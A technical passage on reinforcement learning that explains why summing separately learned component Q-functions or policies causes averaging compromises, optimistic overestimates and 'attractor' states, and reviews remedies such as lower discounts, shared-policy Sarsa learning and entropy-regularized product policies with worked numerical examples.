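A fuzzy controller gives each steering angle a number between 0 and 1 for how well it fits a description such as "roughly towards the target". In *A Fuzzy Logic Based Robot Navigation System*, Yen and Pfluger simulated a robot with two such sets of numbers, one for how desirable each direction is for following the path and one for how far it is allowed, based on the sensor readings. The controller keeps the smaller of the two numbers for each angle, so an angle scores well only if it is both desirable and allowed.

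So far this is a combination of preferences. The trouble comes when the controller has to turn the combined scores into one steering angle. A common method is to take the centre of gravity, which is the average of all the angles weighted by their scores. Suppose the combined scores for −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40 degrees are 0.2, 0.9, 0, 0.7 and 0.3. The centre of gravity is

(−8 − 18 + 0 + 14 + 12) / 2.1 = 0 degrees

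The robot steers straight ahead, the only angle with a score of zero. Saffiotti warns of this outcome for a robot that could avoid an obstacle on the left or on the right. The scores had two peaks, but the averaging in the last step discarded that information.

The robot could take the angle with the highest score, which is −20 degrees in this example. Yen and Pfluger rejected this method because only the strongest rule would then affect the result, and they saw blending rules as one of the strengths of fuzzy logic. They instead divided the scores into separate regions and took the centre of gravity of the largest one. Here the left-hand region is slightly larger, with a total of 1.1 against 1.0, so the robot steers at about −24 degrees. This avoids the gap, but when the regions are nearly equal, a small change in the sensor readings can switch the robot from one side to the other.

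Other designers tried to stop the two peaks from arising. Saffiotti describes one system in which designers must ensure that each component's output has a single peak, and another in which they must state in advance which of two conflicting components dominates. A third lets the bad average occur but reports it to a higher-level part of the system, which breaks the tie. Saffiotti also notes that some controllers described as fuzzy use such simple shapes that their centre of gravity is just the average of the commands.

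#### Voting

In *DAMN* (Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation; Rosenblatt, 1997), the components vote on every available action, and a central arbiter selects one "without the need to average commands". For steering, each component gives every possible turn a vote between −1 and +1, and the arbiter picks the turn with the highest weighted total. Russell and Zimdars's arbitrator later did much the same with Q-values.

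If an obstacle is straight ahead, the obstacle-avoidance component votes against going straight, and this vote stays attached to that action. Support for a left turn and support for a right turn can't combine into support for the turn between them. In tests, the vehicle avoided obstacles and reached its goals with either 75% or 90% of the weight on obstacle avoidance.

Voting can still favour the middle if the votes are spread widely enough. The goal-seeking component votes with a bell curve centred on the turn it prefers, so the condition for two peaks applies to any two components that vote this way. The arbiter then smooths the totals with another bell curve before choosing a turn. If that curve has width m, smoothing widens each component's curve from s to √(s² + m²), so two peaks that were barely separate can merge into one.

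Nor would voting save the vehicle from the first section, since the arbiter would be adding up the same scores.

### Learning from drivers who pass on both sides

Modern robots often learn by imitation, with a neural network trained on recorded human actions. If training minimizes the squared difference between the network's action and the human's, the network averages commands much as the older controllers do.

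Suppose that in the same situation half the drivers steer to −1, passing an obstacle on the left, and half steer to +1, passing on the right. If the network outputs +1, its error is 0 for half the examples and 2² = 4 for the other half, an average of 2. If it outputs 0, its error is 1 for every example. The training therefore favours driving straight at the obstacle, which none of the drivers did. In general, the output with the lowest expected squared error is the mean:

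d/dy E[(a − y)²] = −2(E[a] − y) = 0, so y = E[a]

If 70% of the drivers go left, the network outputs −0.4, which may still cause a collision. The output is an average weighted by the share of drivers on each side, and more demonstrations only make the estimate of that average more accurate.

This only happens when the network's input doesn't indicate which side the driver will choose. If drivers who start slightly to the left always pass on the left, and the input includes the robot's position, the network can learn both manoeuvres. The problem remains for a robot that starts exactly in the middle, or when the choice depended on something missing from the input, such as where the driver planned to go next.

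Minimizing squared error also assumes a single peak, because it gives the same answer as finding the bell curve of fixed width that makes the recorded actions most probable. A network that predicts a separate probability for each of several steering angles can give high probabilities to left and right and a low one to straight ahead. Diffusion policies, which build an action gradually from random noise, can also represent both left and right, and designers can add the scores of several such policies.

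Even then, the robot must sample an action from the distribution instead of using its mean, and it may have to keep to its choice for a while. If it chooses between left and right again several times a second, the turns can largely cancel out, and it will keep approaching the obstacle until it has drifted far enough to one side for the network to favour that side.

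## Why each value function expects to get its own way later

For the vehicle in the first section, each component's value of 0.72 for going straight is correct only if that component controls the vehicle from then on. Adding the two values counts a left swerve and a right swerve at the same moment, but the vehicle can make only one. This error explains what the vehicle does. A badly shaped curve or an averaged command does not, because the components' values are exact and the vehicle adds them action by action.

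In fact it makes neither, as the full run shows.

| Distance | Sum for going straight | Sum for a swerve | What the vehicle does | What it really earns from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.72 + 0.72 = 1.44 | 1.0 | Goes straight | 0.405 |
| 2 | 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 | 0.8 | Goes straight | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Swerves | 0.5 |

At distance 2, each component's value for going straight depends on a last-moment swerve to its own side, so the double counting happens again. The vehicle earns 0.405, whereas following either L or R from the start would have earned 1.0.

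*Optimism* is the overestimate that results from calculating each component's values as if it controlled all later actions. After going straight once, even a perfect driver could earn only 0.72, by swerving at distance 2, so half of the 1.44 was never available. The vehicle then loses more because it repeats the mistake one step later.

### Swapping the maximum and the sum

In symbols, the rule that defines the Q-function of a component's best policy is the *Bellman equation*:

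Qᵢ(s, a) = E[rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action a′. Multiplying by the weights and adding gives the summed value. With r for the combined reward, this is

S(s, a) = E[r + γ Σ wᵢ max Qᵢ(s′, a′)]

Each component has its own maximum, so each can use a different next action. A real agent has to choose one action for all of them, which means adding first and taking the maximum afterwards. With weights that aren't negative, the sum of the maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sums, so

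S(s, a) ≥ E[r + γ max S(s′, a′)]

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) traces the overestimate to this swap. The two sides are equal only if every possible next state has an action that is best for all the components.

It follows that the summed value is never too low. Let π* be the best policy for the combined reward. No policy can earn component i more than its own best policy does, so

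Q*(s, a) = Σ wᵢQᵢ^π*(s, a) ≤ Σ wᵢQᵢ(s, a) = S(s, a)

where Q* is the true Q-function of the combined reward.

We can also say exactly how large the error is. Let D(s) be the disagreement in state s, meaning the sum of the components' maxima minus the maximum of their sum. Substituting it into the equation for S gives

S(s, a) = E[r + γD(s′) + γ max S(s′, a′)]

This is the ordinary Bellman equation for a different reward, r + γD(s′). An agent that adds exact Q-functions therefore behaves like a perfect single learner that receives a bonus for reaching states where its components disagree. For the vehicle, D is 1.6 − 0.9 = 0.7 at distance 2 and 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 at distance 1. The discounted bonuses add up to 0.63 + 0.405 = 1.035. Adding the 0.405 that the vehicle actually earns gives the 1.44 in the table.

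If every action brought the same bonus, the ranking of actions would not change, so optimism would do no harm. But swerving ends the run and brings no bonus, while going straight leads to two more states where the components disagree, and disagreement produces the bonus. The animal in the second section chose the meadow for the same reason. One component favours the berries there and the other favours the spring, whereas in the thicket both favour the same leaves, so there is no bonus.

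Singh and Cohn, in *How to Dynamically Merge Markov Decision Processes*, had already used the sum of the components' best values as an upper limit. If no reward is negative, the best achievable value of a state is at most that sum and at least the largest of the components' best values. The vehicle at distance 3 has an upper limit of 2 and a lower limit of 1, and its true best value is 1. They also tested an agent that acts on the sum, in a five-by-five grid where it earned 1.0 for each piece of food and 0.5 for every step on which it avoided a predator. The agent moved twice as fast as the predator, and on 10% of steps it moved at random. It needed no further training to act on the sum, but it earned well below the best possible reward.

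Singh and Cohn used the two limits to search for the best policy, discarding any action whose upper limit was below another action's lower limit. Their method found the optimum four to five times faster when it started from the component solutions than when it started from nothing, which took nearly a million updates. So separately learned values can speed up the search for a joint policy even when their sum is a poor guide to action.

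(For the randomized policies in Haarnoja's robot experiments, Haarnoja and colleagues prove a limit on the overestimate, and *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) gives the exact amount to subtract.)

### Attractors

An agent that can wait may do much worse than the vehicle, which can't wait because every step either takes it closer to the obstacle or ends the run.

Laroche and colleagues give a minimal example. An agent can stay where it is, collect a reward r₁ that matters only to the first component, or collect a reward r₂ that matters only to the second. Collecting either reward ends the run. The two rewards have summed values of r₁ and r₂. Staying put is worth γr₁ to the first component, whose policy would collect r₁ at the next step, and γr₂ to the second, so its summed value is

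γ(r₁ + r₂)

The agent stays if γ(r₁ + r₂) is larger than both r₁ and r₂, where γ is the discount factor. With equal rewards, this happens when γ is above 0.5. With rewards of 3 and 1, γ must be above 0.75.

After the agent stays put once, it's in the same state with the same values, so it keeps staying and never collects either reward. With a discount of 0.9 and two rewards of 1, the summed value of staying is 1.8, but the agent earns nothing.

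The agent resembles Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't choose between two equally good options, but it can get stuck even when the rewards are unequal. If they are 3 and 2 and the discount is 0.9, staying has a summed value of 4.5, and the agent takes neither reward. A rule for breaking ties doesn't help, since there is no tie.

Laroche and colleagues define an *attractor* as a state s in which

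max S(s, a) < γ Σ wᵢ max Qᵢ(s, a)

The left side is the summed value of the best available action, and the right side is the summed value that waiting one step without reward would have. A state is therefore an attractor exactly when the agent would stay in it if it had an action for doing so.

By this definition, the vehicle is in an attractor all along. At distance 3, the best available sum is 1.44, while waiting would give 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If the vehicle had brakes, it would stop in front of the obstacle and stay there, and its expected reward would fall from 0.405 to 0.

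#### Three fruits and a wall

Attractors also occur when the agent has no action meant for waiting. In another example from Laroche and colleagues, an agent on a grid has a wall to the south and a fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. Each fruit is worth 1. Any step towards one fruit takes the agent further from the other two. Walking into the wall leaves the agent where it is.

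A step towards a fruit makes that fruit worth γ and each of the others γ³, because the agent would have to come back first. Walking into the wall keeps all three at the same distance and makes each worth γ². The sums are

- γ + 2γ³ for a step north, east or west
- 3γ² for walking into the wall

Walking into the wall has the highest summed value when the discount is above 0.5. At 0.9 the margin is small, 2.43 against about 2.36 for the next best action, but the agent makes the same comparison at every step, so it keeps walking into the wall. It could have earned about 1.88 by collecting the fruits one after another.

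#### Why random moves don't cure it

Laroche and colleagues write that adding randomness won't help. This is slightly too strong for the two-reward example, where a random move can end the run with a reward. With two rewards of 1 and a discount of 0.9, the agent's expected return rises from 0 to about 0.42 if it picks one of its three actions at random on a tenth of its steps. This is still less than half of what it would earn by collecting a reward immediately.

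Random steps help even less with the three fruits. After an accidental step north, the agent is next to the northern fruit. But the sum for taking it is 1 + 2γ⁴, or about 2.31, while the sum for stepping back south is again 2.43, so the agent returns to the wall. It gets a fruit only if another accidental step takes it to one before it returns.

An agent can also be stuck while it keeps moving. Laroche and colleagues describe a group of attractor states in which one action moves the agent at random within the group and the others collect rewards. The agent then wanders forever without collecting any rewards. Someone watching might not notice the problem, because the agent never stands still.

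### When attractors can't occur

One guarantee applies if every component is *progressive*, which means that none of its actions is worse than losing a turn:

Qᵢ(s, a) ≥ γ max Qᵢ(s, a′) for every action a

Adding these inequalities over the components shows that no action has a summed value below that of waiting, so no state can be an attractor. Laroche and colleagues suggest the example of resource scheduling, with one component for each task's progress. Working on one task may delay another but doesn't undo its progress. The condition fails in navigation, where a step towards one goal can be a step away from another. It also fails when reaching one goal can end the run before the agent has reached the others, as with the vehicle.

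The proof also works under a weaker condition. A state is not an attractor if it has an action that every component values at least as highly as a lost turn. For example, a robot between two charging stations and a parcel is not in an attractor if it can take a step that moves it no further from any of the three.

The second guarantee depends on the discount. Suppose the outcomes of actions are certain, the agent can undo every action in one step, and no reward is negative. Then no state is an attractor if

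γ ≤ 1 / (number of actions − 1)

To see why, group the components by the action they rank first. Let V be the total value of the most valuable group, and let U be the total value of all the other groups. If the agent takes that group's action, the group keeps its full value V. The other components lose at most two steps, one for the move and one for undoing it, so they keep at least γ²U. Waiting would be worth γ(V + U). The action is therefore at least as good as waiting whenever

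V + γ²U ≥ γ(V + U)

which simplifies to V ≥ γU. There are at most as many groups as actions, and V is the largest, so U is at most V times the number of actions minus 1. This gives the limit on γ.

With four directions of movement, the limit on the discount is 1/3. It can't be raised in general, because a square with a fruit on each of its four sides is an attractor at any discount between 1/3 and 1. But an agent can't stay on that square. It can stay if one side is a wall, but then there can be fruits on only three sides, so Laroche and colleagues relax the limit for getting stuck to 1/2.

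Both guarantees ensure that the agent keeps making progress towards some goal, but neither makes it optimal. It may still pursue the goals in a bad order.

### Pac-Boy

Laroche and colleagues tested this in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of the arcade game Pac-Man. The player moves through an 11 by 11 maze with 76 open squares. At the start of each game, every square except the player's own has a 50% chance of holding a fruit. The player gains 1 point for each fruit and loses 10 for touching either of the two randomly moving ghosts. The game ends when the fruit is gone or after 300 steps.

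The full game has about 10²⁸ states. The agent had one component for each possible fruit and one for each ghost. Each fruit component received only the player's position and whether its fruit was still there, and each ghost component received only the positions of the player and its ghost. Training lasted 50 rounds of 20,000 steps, with 80 test games after each round. Eating every fruit without touching a ghost would score 37.5 on average, and moving at random scored about −80.

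When each component assumed its own best policy and the discount factor was 0.9, the player went straight to the middle of the maze and stopped, moving again only when a ghost came close. It avoided the ghosts perfectly but scored barely better than a simple learner without separate components. With a discount factor of 0.4, the same design was nearly optimal.

Most of this game's rewards fit the theory, since fruits are never negative and the player can always step back. The ghosts' penalties break the condition about negative rewards, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the whole game. Still, the agent behaved as the relaxed limit of 1/2 predicts, both at a discount of 0.4, which is below the limit, and at 0.9, which is far above it. Two discounts are too few to show at what value the agent starts getting stuck.

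Optimistic values have the advantage of being easy to learn. In a smaller experiment, Laroche and colleagues placed five fruits on a five-by-five grid and trained neural networks on 1,000 example states. Some networks learned the value of the best route through all the fruits. Others learned the optimistic sum, which needs only the distance from the player to each fruit. With perfect values, the best-route value worked far better than the optimistic sum. With values learned from so few examples, the optimistic sum worked better, except when the discount was close to 1, where it did very badly. So an agent with little training data might do better with a slightly wrong value function that is easier to learn than with the correct one.

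### Shortening the horizon

The success at a discount of 0.4 suggests an easy remedy, lowering the discount so that the components' later actions hardly count. At the extreme, the agent looks only one step ahead and the one-step argument applies. *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) confirms for robot control that the components' optimal Q-functions sum to the true Q-function over a single step, and analyzes how far the two diverge as the horizon grows. The error is smaller when the components' Q-functions overlap more.

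But lowering the discount factor also changes the agent's objective. Suppose the agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 3 after a delay of three steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth about 2.19 now, so the agent should wait. At 0.4 it's worth about 0.19, so the agent takes the 1. This didn't matter much in Pac-Boy, where always going for the nearest fruit is nearly optimal, but it would matter on a long journey with nothing to collect on the way.

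Distant rewards can also become too small to learn. At a discount of 0.4, a fruit ten steps away is worth 0.4⁹, or about 0.0003, while at 0.9 it is worth 0.39. To test this, Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the reward that each component received at each step, with a standard deviation of either 0.01 or 0.1. The noise averaged zero, so the correct values stayed the same. The agent with the 0.4 discount could reliably detect only nearby fruits. Another design with a discount of 0.9 did better even when its noise had 100 times the variance.

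The low discount also limits what we can conclude from some successful agents with several aims. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues for keeping objectives separate, partly because many bodily needs, such as holding a temperature, are constraints to satisfy, and partly because agents with competing "selves" have outperformed agents with a single reward. For the second point, it cites the simulated animals of Dulberg and colleagues, which used a discount of 0.5. Two equal rewards create an attractor only when the discount is above 0.5, so these good results don't show how the animals would have done with a longer horizon.

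### Scoring every component under random behaviour

Another remedy keeps the discount and changes the policy that the components assume. The three-line argument for adding values works if all the components assume the same policy π, and *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) states the result for Q-functions:

Q^π(s, a) = Σ wᵢQᵢ^π(s, a)

The simplest shared policy is to choose every later action at random. Each component then averages over next actions instead of taking the maximum. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so adding the components' values does not make the total optimistic.

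This saves the vehicle by making it swerve at distance 3. At distance 1, a random choice among the three actions is worth (0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.33 in total. Going straight from distance 2 is then worth 0.9 × 0.33 = 0.3, and a random choice there is worth (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.3)/3 = 0.63. Going straight from distance 3 is worth 0.9 × 0.63 = 0.57, well below the 1.0 for swerving.

These values would be correct if the agent were going to behave randomly, but it won't. Choosing the best action by them guarantees only that the agent does at least as well as a random one. The agent chooses badly near danger, as in the bridge example that Laroche and colleagues mention. Suppose the far side gives a reward of 1, and on each step the agent can walk forwards or fall off either edge, for a reward of −1. If it needs two more steps once it is on the bridge, choosing randomly among the three moves from there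 is worth about −0.78, ignoring discounts. So the agent doesn't cross, although walking forwards three times is safe.

In Pac-Boy, an agent that scored its components this way rarely ate all the fruit, because it kept away from the ghosts even when they were far off. The method still reached above-human performance on a hard problem, the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017). *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes that game as a domain with many independent sources of reward. According to Laroche and colleagues, the agent was too cautious in Ms. Pac-Man as well, and the designers had to adjust the scale of the values to the number of fruits left.

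### Scoring every component under the policy actually followed

The natural policy for the components to share is the one the agent actually follows, as Russell and Zimdars proposed in 2003. In ordinary Q-learning, each component updates its value for an action using the reward and the value of its own best action in the next state. In Sarsa, it instead uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. Russell and Zimdars found that the agent reaches the best overall policy when its components learn by Sarsa, but a worse one with Q-learning.

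Suppose the vehicle breaks ties between left and right by going left. At distance 1 it will swerve left, which is worth 0.5 under L and 0 under R. Going straight from distance 2 is then worth 0.45 under L and 0 under R, so swerving left, worth 0.8, is better. Going straight from distance 3 is worth 0.72 under L and 0 under R. The sum for going straight is now 0.72, less than the 1.0 for swerving, so the vehicle swerves at once. R's value for going straight has dropped from 0.72 to 0 because this vehicle won't pass on the right.

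If the vehicle broke ties at random, L and R would each get half of these amounts for going straight, and the total would be the same because it is a plain sum. Vamplew and colleagues found that when the overall score is instead a nonlinear function of several average rewards, random tie-breaking, or a preferred action that keeps changing during training, is enough to cause errors even in a deterministic environment.

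Laroche and colleagues call a version of this method *empathic* planning, and their proof that it works takes three lines. Let a* be the next action that maximizes the sum, which is what the agent will take. Every component uses a*, so

S(s, a) = E[r + γ Σ wᵢQᵢ(s′, a*)]

S(s, a) = E[r + γS(s′, a*)]

S(s, a) = E[r + γ max S(s′, a′)]

The last line is the Bellman equation for the combined reward, which has only one solution when γ is below 1, so S must be the true Q-function. If the components also share a learning rate, their updates add up to exactly the update a single Q-learner would make on the combined reward.

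#### When components see only part of the state

The proof assumes that every component receives the full state, because otherwise it can't predict a*. The rabbit's food module receives the positions of the rabbit and the food but not the wolf. Suppose the food is two steps away. If the wolf is far off, the rabbit will eat, so the correct value for the module is about 1. If the wolf is close, the rabbit will flee, so the correct value is about 0. The module can store only one number for both cases. If they are equally common, it learns a value of about 0.5, which is too low when the wolf is far off and too high when it is close.

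The stored number also depends on how often the rabbit flees. That depends on the policy, which depends on the stored numbers, so the module's target shifts as the agent learns. Laroche and colleagues therefore cannot guarantee that learning will settle, though it always did in their experiments. Their Pac-Boy agent learned a nearly optimal policy within ten rounds at a discount of 0.9, but it sometimes had trouble with the last few fruits. According to the abstract of Russell and Zimdars's paper, much smaller state spaces also suffice in some cases. A designer who gives each component a narrow view relies on results like these, because the theorem no longer applies.

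A shared policy also does not make rewards comparable. The modules learned by Sarsa in Simpkins and Isbell's experiment, where multiplying the wolf module's rewards by ten lowered the rabbit's score. Those modules correctly predicted what the rabbit would do, but the sum gave the wolf too much weight.

#### Recent work with a shared policy

Several recent systems split a reward into components but train only one policy, so this optimism doesn't arise. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) uses a separate value estimate for each component of a robot's reward, computes a suggested policy change from each estimate, and adds up the changes. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) breaks down an existing policy's value by component and time step, so an engineer can see when the agent will collect each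 kind of reward.

*Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) proves a limit on how much combined reward a model loses if training scores the reward components separately. The theorem concerns models that process images and text and are trained by comparing groups of sampled answers. The limit is low when the components' rewards vary independently, as they roughly do for an answer's format and its accuracy. But all the components train the same model, so the theorem does not cover components that each assume a policy of their own. Covariance would also be a poor test of conflict in the vehicle example. If the vehicle always passed on the left, R's reward would always be 0, so its covariance with L's reward would be 0 too, although their best policies conflict completely.

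#### What a shared policy costs

When a component learns under a shared policy, its values apply only to that policy. *Value Function Decomposition* points out that a designer can change the weights and immediately see how the same behaviour would score. But if the new weights change the behaviour, the stored values no longer describe what the agent does, and every component has to learn again. The same happens when the designer adds or removes a component. For example, the vehicle's R component correctly learned alongside L that going straight is worth nothing to it, but that value would be wrong if R later drove alone.

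This loses much of the reduction in training that made adding Q-functions attractive, because each combination of tasks has its own joint policy, for which the components have to relearn their values.

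## What entropy regularization removes and what it leaves

Components that share a policy can't easily be reused, so a designer may prefer to keep training them separately and change what each one learns. *Entropy regularization* rewards a component for keeping its choices random as well as for doing its task. If passing on the right is as good as passing on the left, a component trained this way sometimes does one and sometimes the other, and another component can then determine which side is chosen.

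### Rewarding randomness

The *entropy* of a policy in a given state measures how widely it spreads its probability over the actions:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 if one action is certain, 0.69 if two actions are equally likely, and 1.10 if three are. An entropy-regularized agent maximizes

E[Σ γᵗ(rₜ + αH(π(·|sₜ)))]

so at every step it receives the usual reward plus α times the entropy of its policy. The temperature α sets how much randomness is worth, and a temperature of zero gives ordinary reward maximization.

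The *soft Q-function* gives the value of an action under this objective. It counts the rewards and also the entropy bonuses from later steps. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, compute it with a soft version of the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γV(s′)]

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

The second line replaces the maximum over actions with a *soft maximum*. With n actions, this is never below the highest Q-value and never more than α log n above it. (For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum.)

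The best policy under this objective is

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α)

which is called a Boltzmann policy. To see where the exponential comes from, consider a small shift of probability from one action to another. If the policy is already the best one, the shift gains nothing, which means that Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) must be the same for every action. Solving for π gives an exponential. For example, if three actions have soft values of 1, 1 and 0 and the temperature is 0.5, the policy takes them 47%, 47% and 6% of the time.

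Earlier, when we asked what counts as endorsing an action, we applied the exponential to ordinary Q-values. That makes the current choice random but adds no value for reaching states where the agent will have many good options. A soft Q-function does add that value, but doing so has a drawback.

### Adding values multiplies policies

The formula for the Boltzmann policy can be turned round to give Qᵢ = α log πᵢ + Vᵢ. Since Vᵢ is the same for every action, it has no effect on the choice between them. A weighted sum of two soft Q-functions therefore gives the policy

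π(a|s) ∝ π₁(a|s)^w₁ × π₂(a|s)^w₂

This is the *product policy*. With weights of 1, it multiplies each action's two probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1. With weights of 1/2, it takes the square root of each product before rescaling, which is the same as averaging the log-probabilities.

An action is likely in a product of policies only if both components give it a reasonable probability. If the obstacle component gives a collision a probability of 0.001, the collision stays unlikely even if the second component gives it a high probability. Multiplying all of one component's rewards by ten has the same effect on its policy as dividing its temperature by ten. Either change makes the policy sharper, which gives the component more influence on the product. Oversized wolf rewards would therefore still be a problem for the rabbit.

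The product of two policies can also create a compromise that neither would usually choose. Suppose one policy passes on the left with probability 0.68, takes the middle action with probability 0.30 and passes on the right with probability 0.02, and the other policy is its mirror image. Their normalized product takes the middle action most often.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
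| Second component | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Average of the log-probabilities | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Sum of the log-probabilities | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.12 |

Each component takes the middle action less than a third of the time, but the product takes it most of the time. This is because each component gives the other's favourite action a probability of 0.02, while neither gives the middle action such a low probability. In general, the middle action becomes the likeliest when its probability exceeds the geometric mean of the other two, which here is 0.12. This is the earlier condition 2m > h + l, applied to log-probabilities.

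Favoring the middle action is correct if the choice ends the run and the soft values are exact, because the middle action then has the highest combined reward. But if each component gives the middle a probability of 0.30 because its value assumes a later swerve to its own side, multiplying the probabilities leads to the same error as adding the values in the vehicle example.

### Letting another task decide

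Entropy regularization works well when one task has several solutions and the other prefers one of them. Suppose the obstacle component assigns probabilities of 0.495 to left, 0.01 to straight and 0.495 to right, while a path-following component prefers right and assigns 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. In their normalized product, the probability of going right is about 0.71, left 0.28 and straight less than 0.01.

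Suppose the obstacle component has settled on going left, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The product then goes left 96% of the time, although going right would be just as safe and better for following the path. The components conflict only because the obstacle component happened to learn to avoid the obstacle by going left.

Entropy regularization isn't strictly necessary to preserve a tie between two actions, since an exact ordinary Q-function also gives them equal values. If the obstacle component values left and right at 1 and straight at 0, adding a slight preference for right makes right the highest-valued action. The tie is lost if the designer combines deterministic policies, which output a single action, or if the learned values are accurate only near the actions the component usually takes.

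A component that commits early in training may know little about its other options. Haarnoja and colleagues tested this in 2017 by comparing soft Q-learning with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which trains one network to estimate ordinary Q-values and another to output the best action. In one test, a point could move to any of four goals placed symmetrically around it. The soft policy went to all four, while DDPG committed to one at random. In another, a simulated snake earned reward for swimming forwards or backwards, with a large bonus for crossing a finish line ahead of it. Every soft policy learned to swim forwards, but 20% of the DDPG policies settled on swimming backwards. In a third, a four-legged robot had to get through a maze with two passages that looked alike at first, but a barrier blocked the upper one. All the soft policies found the way through, compared with 60%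 of the DDPG policies.

These tests show that an ordinary learner can end up with experience of only one option. Its values for the others are then guesses, and adding another component's values may give a sum that depends on those guesses. The tests studied exploration with a single reward, so they don't show that adding the soft values works well.

*Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) uses entropy regularization to keep choices open for lower-priority tasks. Rietz and colleagues rank the tasks by priority. In each state, the top task permits any action whose value is within a margin ε of its best, and the next task can choose only from this set, called the *action indifference space*. In the sum, the top task contributes log 1 = 0 for a permitted action and log 0, or minus infinity, for a forbidden one, so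 a forbidden action stays excluded however highly a lower task values it. Entropy regularization helps to find many near-optimal actions, which makes the permitted set larger.

The vehicle's behavior depends heavily on the margin ε. If component L has priority and ε is 0.2, only the left swerve is permitted at distance 3. If ε is 0.3, going straight is also permitted, because its value of 0.72 is within 0.3 of the best. Both actions then have zero value for component R, because R's values in this method take L's restrictions into account, and those permit only a left swerve at distance 2. The vehicle therefore chooses at random between swerving left and going straight, even though swerving has the higher value for L.

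### Two aims that need different sides

The vehicle's original conflict comes from the rewards, not from an accident of training. L is rewarded only for passing on the left and R only for passing on the right, so neither has a second solution that entropy regularization could keep open.

To test how much randomness helps, we give both components soft Q-functions with a temperature of 0.1. At distance 3, L's soft value for swerving left is still 1, because swerving ends the run and there are no later entropy bonuses. Its soft value for going straight is 0.72, almost the same as before. Averaging L and R gives 0.72 for going straight and 0.5 for each swerve, so the product policy goes straight 82% of the time.

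If we again count a reward of 1 for passing on either side, the product policy earns 0.65 on average. That is more than the 0.405 from always taking the action with the highest ordinary sum, because the vehicle now sometimes swerves early by chance. But L's own soft policy earns 0.98, so the combination still suffers from destructive interference, even with exact values and policies that give every action some probability.

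The correct soft Q-function for the averaged reward assigns 0.44 to going straight and 0.5 to a swerve. An agent using it would go straight 21% of the time. The rest of the problem comes from optimism, because each component still takes its own soft maximum over the next action.

### How far off the sum can be

Haarnoja and colleagues (2018) proved that the error is limited by how much the components' policies differ. Their proof uses two components, each with weight 1/2, and a temperature of 1. Q̄ denotes the average of the two soft Q-functions, and Q* denotes the correct soft Q-function of the averaged reward.

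To measure the difference between two policies, take the square root of the product of their probabilities for each action and add up the results:

B = Σ √(π₁(a)π₂(a))

This overlap is 1 if the policies are identical and 0 if they have no action in common. The *Rényi divergence of order 1/2* is

D½ = −2 log B

so it is zero for identical policies and grows as the overlap shrinks. Take a sharp policy with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 and its mirror image, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. Their overlap is 0.212 + 0.05 + 0.212 = 0.474, and the divergence is 1.49. For a softer pair, with 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 and its mirror image, the overlap is 0.957 and the divergence is only 0.09.

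#### Lemma 1: the error in the value

The first result is that

Q̄(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a) ≥ Q̄(s, a) − C(s, a)

where C satisfies

C(s, a) = γE[½D½(s′) + max C(s′, a′)]

and D½(s′) is the divergence between the two policies in the next state. The proof starts with the averaged function Q̄ and repeatedly applies the soft Bellman equation for the averaged reward, which must eventually turn it into Q*.

1. The first update needs the soft maximum of Q̄ in the next state, log Σ exp Q̄(s′, a′).
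2. At a temperature of 1, each Qᵢ equals Vᵢ + log πᵢ. Substituting this gives ½(V₁ + V₂) + log B, which is ½(V₁ + V₂) − ½D½.
3. The averaged reward plus the discounted expectation of ½(V₁ + V₂) is just Q̄ again. The update has therefore lowered Q̄ by exactly γE[½D½].
4. The next update starts from these lower values. The reduction may differ from action to action, so the proof subtracts the largest one, which is safe but often too much. This is the maximum in the equation for C.

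D½ is never negative, so no update can raise the values. This proves the other half of the lemma, that Q̄ is never too low.

(The lemma as printed has D½ where the proof arrives at ½D½. Both versions are true, but the printed one allows an error twice as large.)

At other temperatures, the divergence has to be multiplied by α. For the vehicle at a temperature of 0.1, C is 0.39 for going straight from distance 3, so the lemma bounds the correct value, which is 0.44, between 0.33 and 0.72.

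#### Theorem 1: the loss from acting on it

An overestimate does no harm unless it changes what the agent does, so a second result concerns the value of following the product policy. If Q^π̄ is the soft Q-function of that policy for the averaged reward, then

Q^π̄(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a) − L(s, a)

L(s, a) = γE[C(s′, a′) + L(s′, a′)]

Here the next action a′ comes from the product policy. At every later step, the agent may lose up to C by choosing according to Q̄ instead of Q*, and L is the discounted sum of these possible losses. The proof needs only the lemma, because the product policy gives too much probability to actions that Q̄ overrates, but Q̄ can't overrate any of them by more than C.

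The loss is small if the two policies mostly agree in the states the combined agent visits and would also agree in the states it could reach from there. It doesn't matter if they disagree in states the agent never visits.

#### Why the bound is loose

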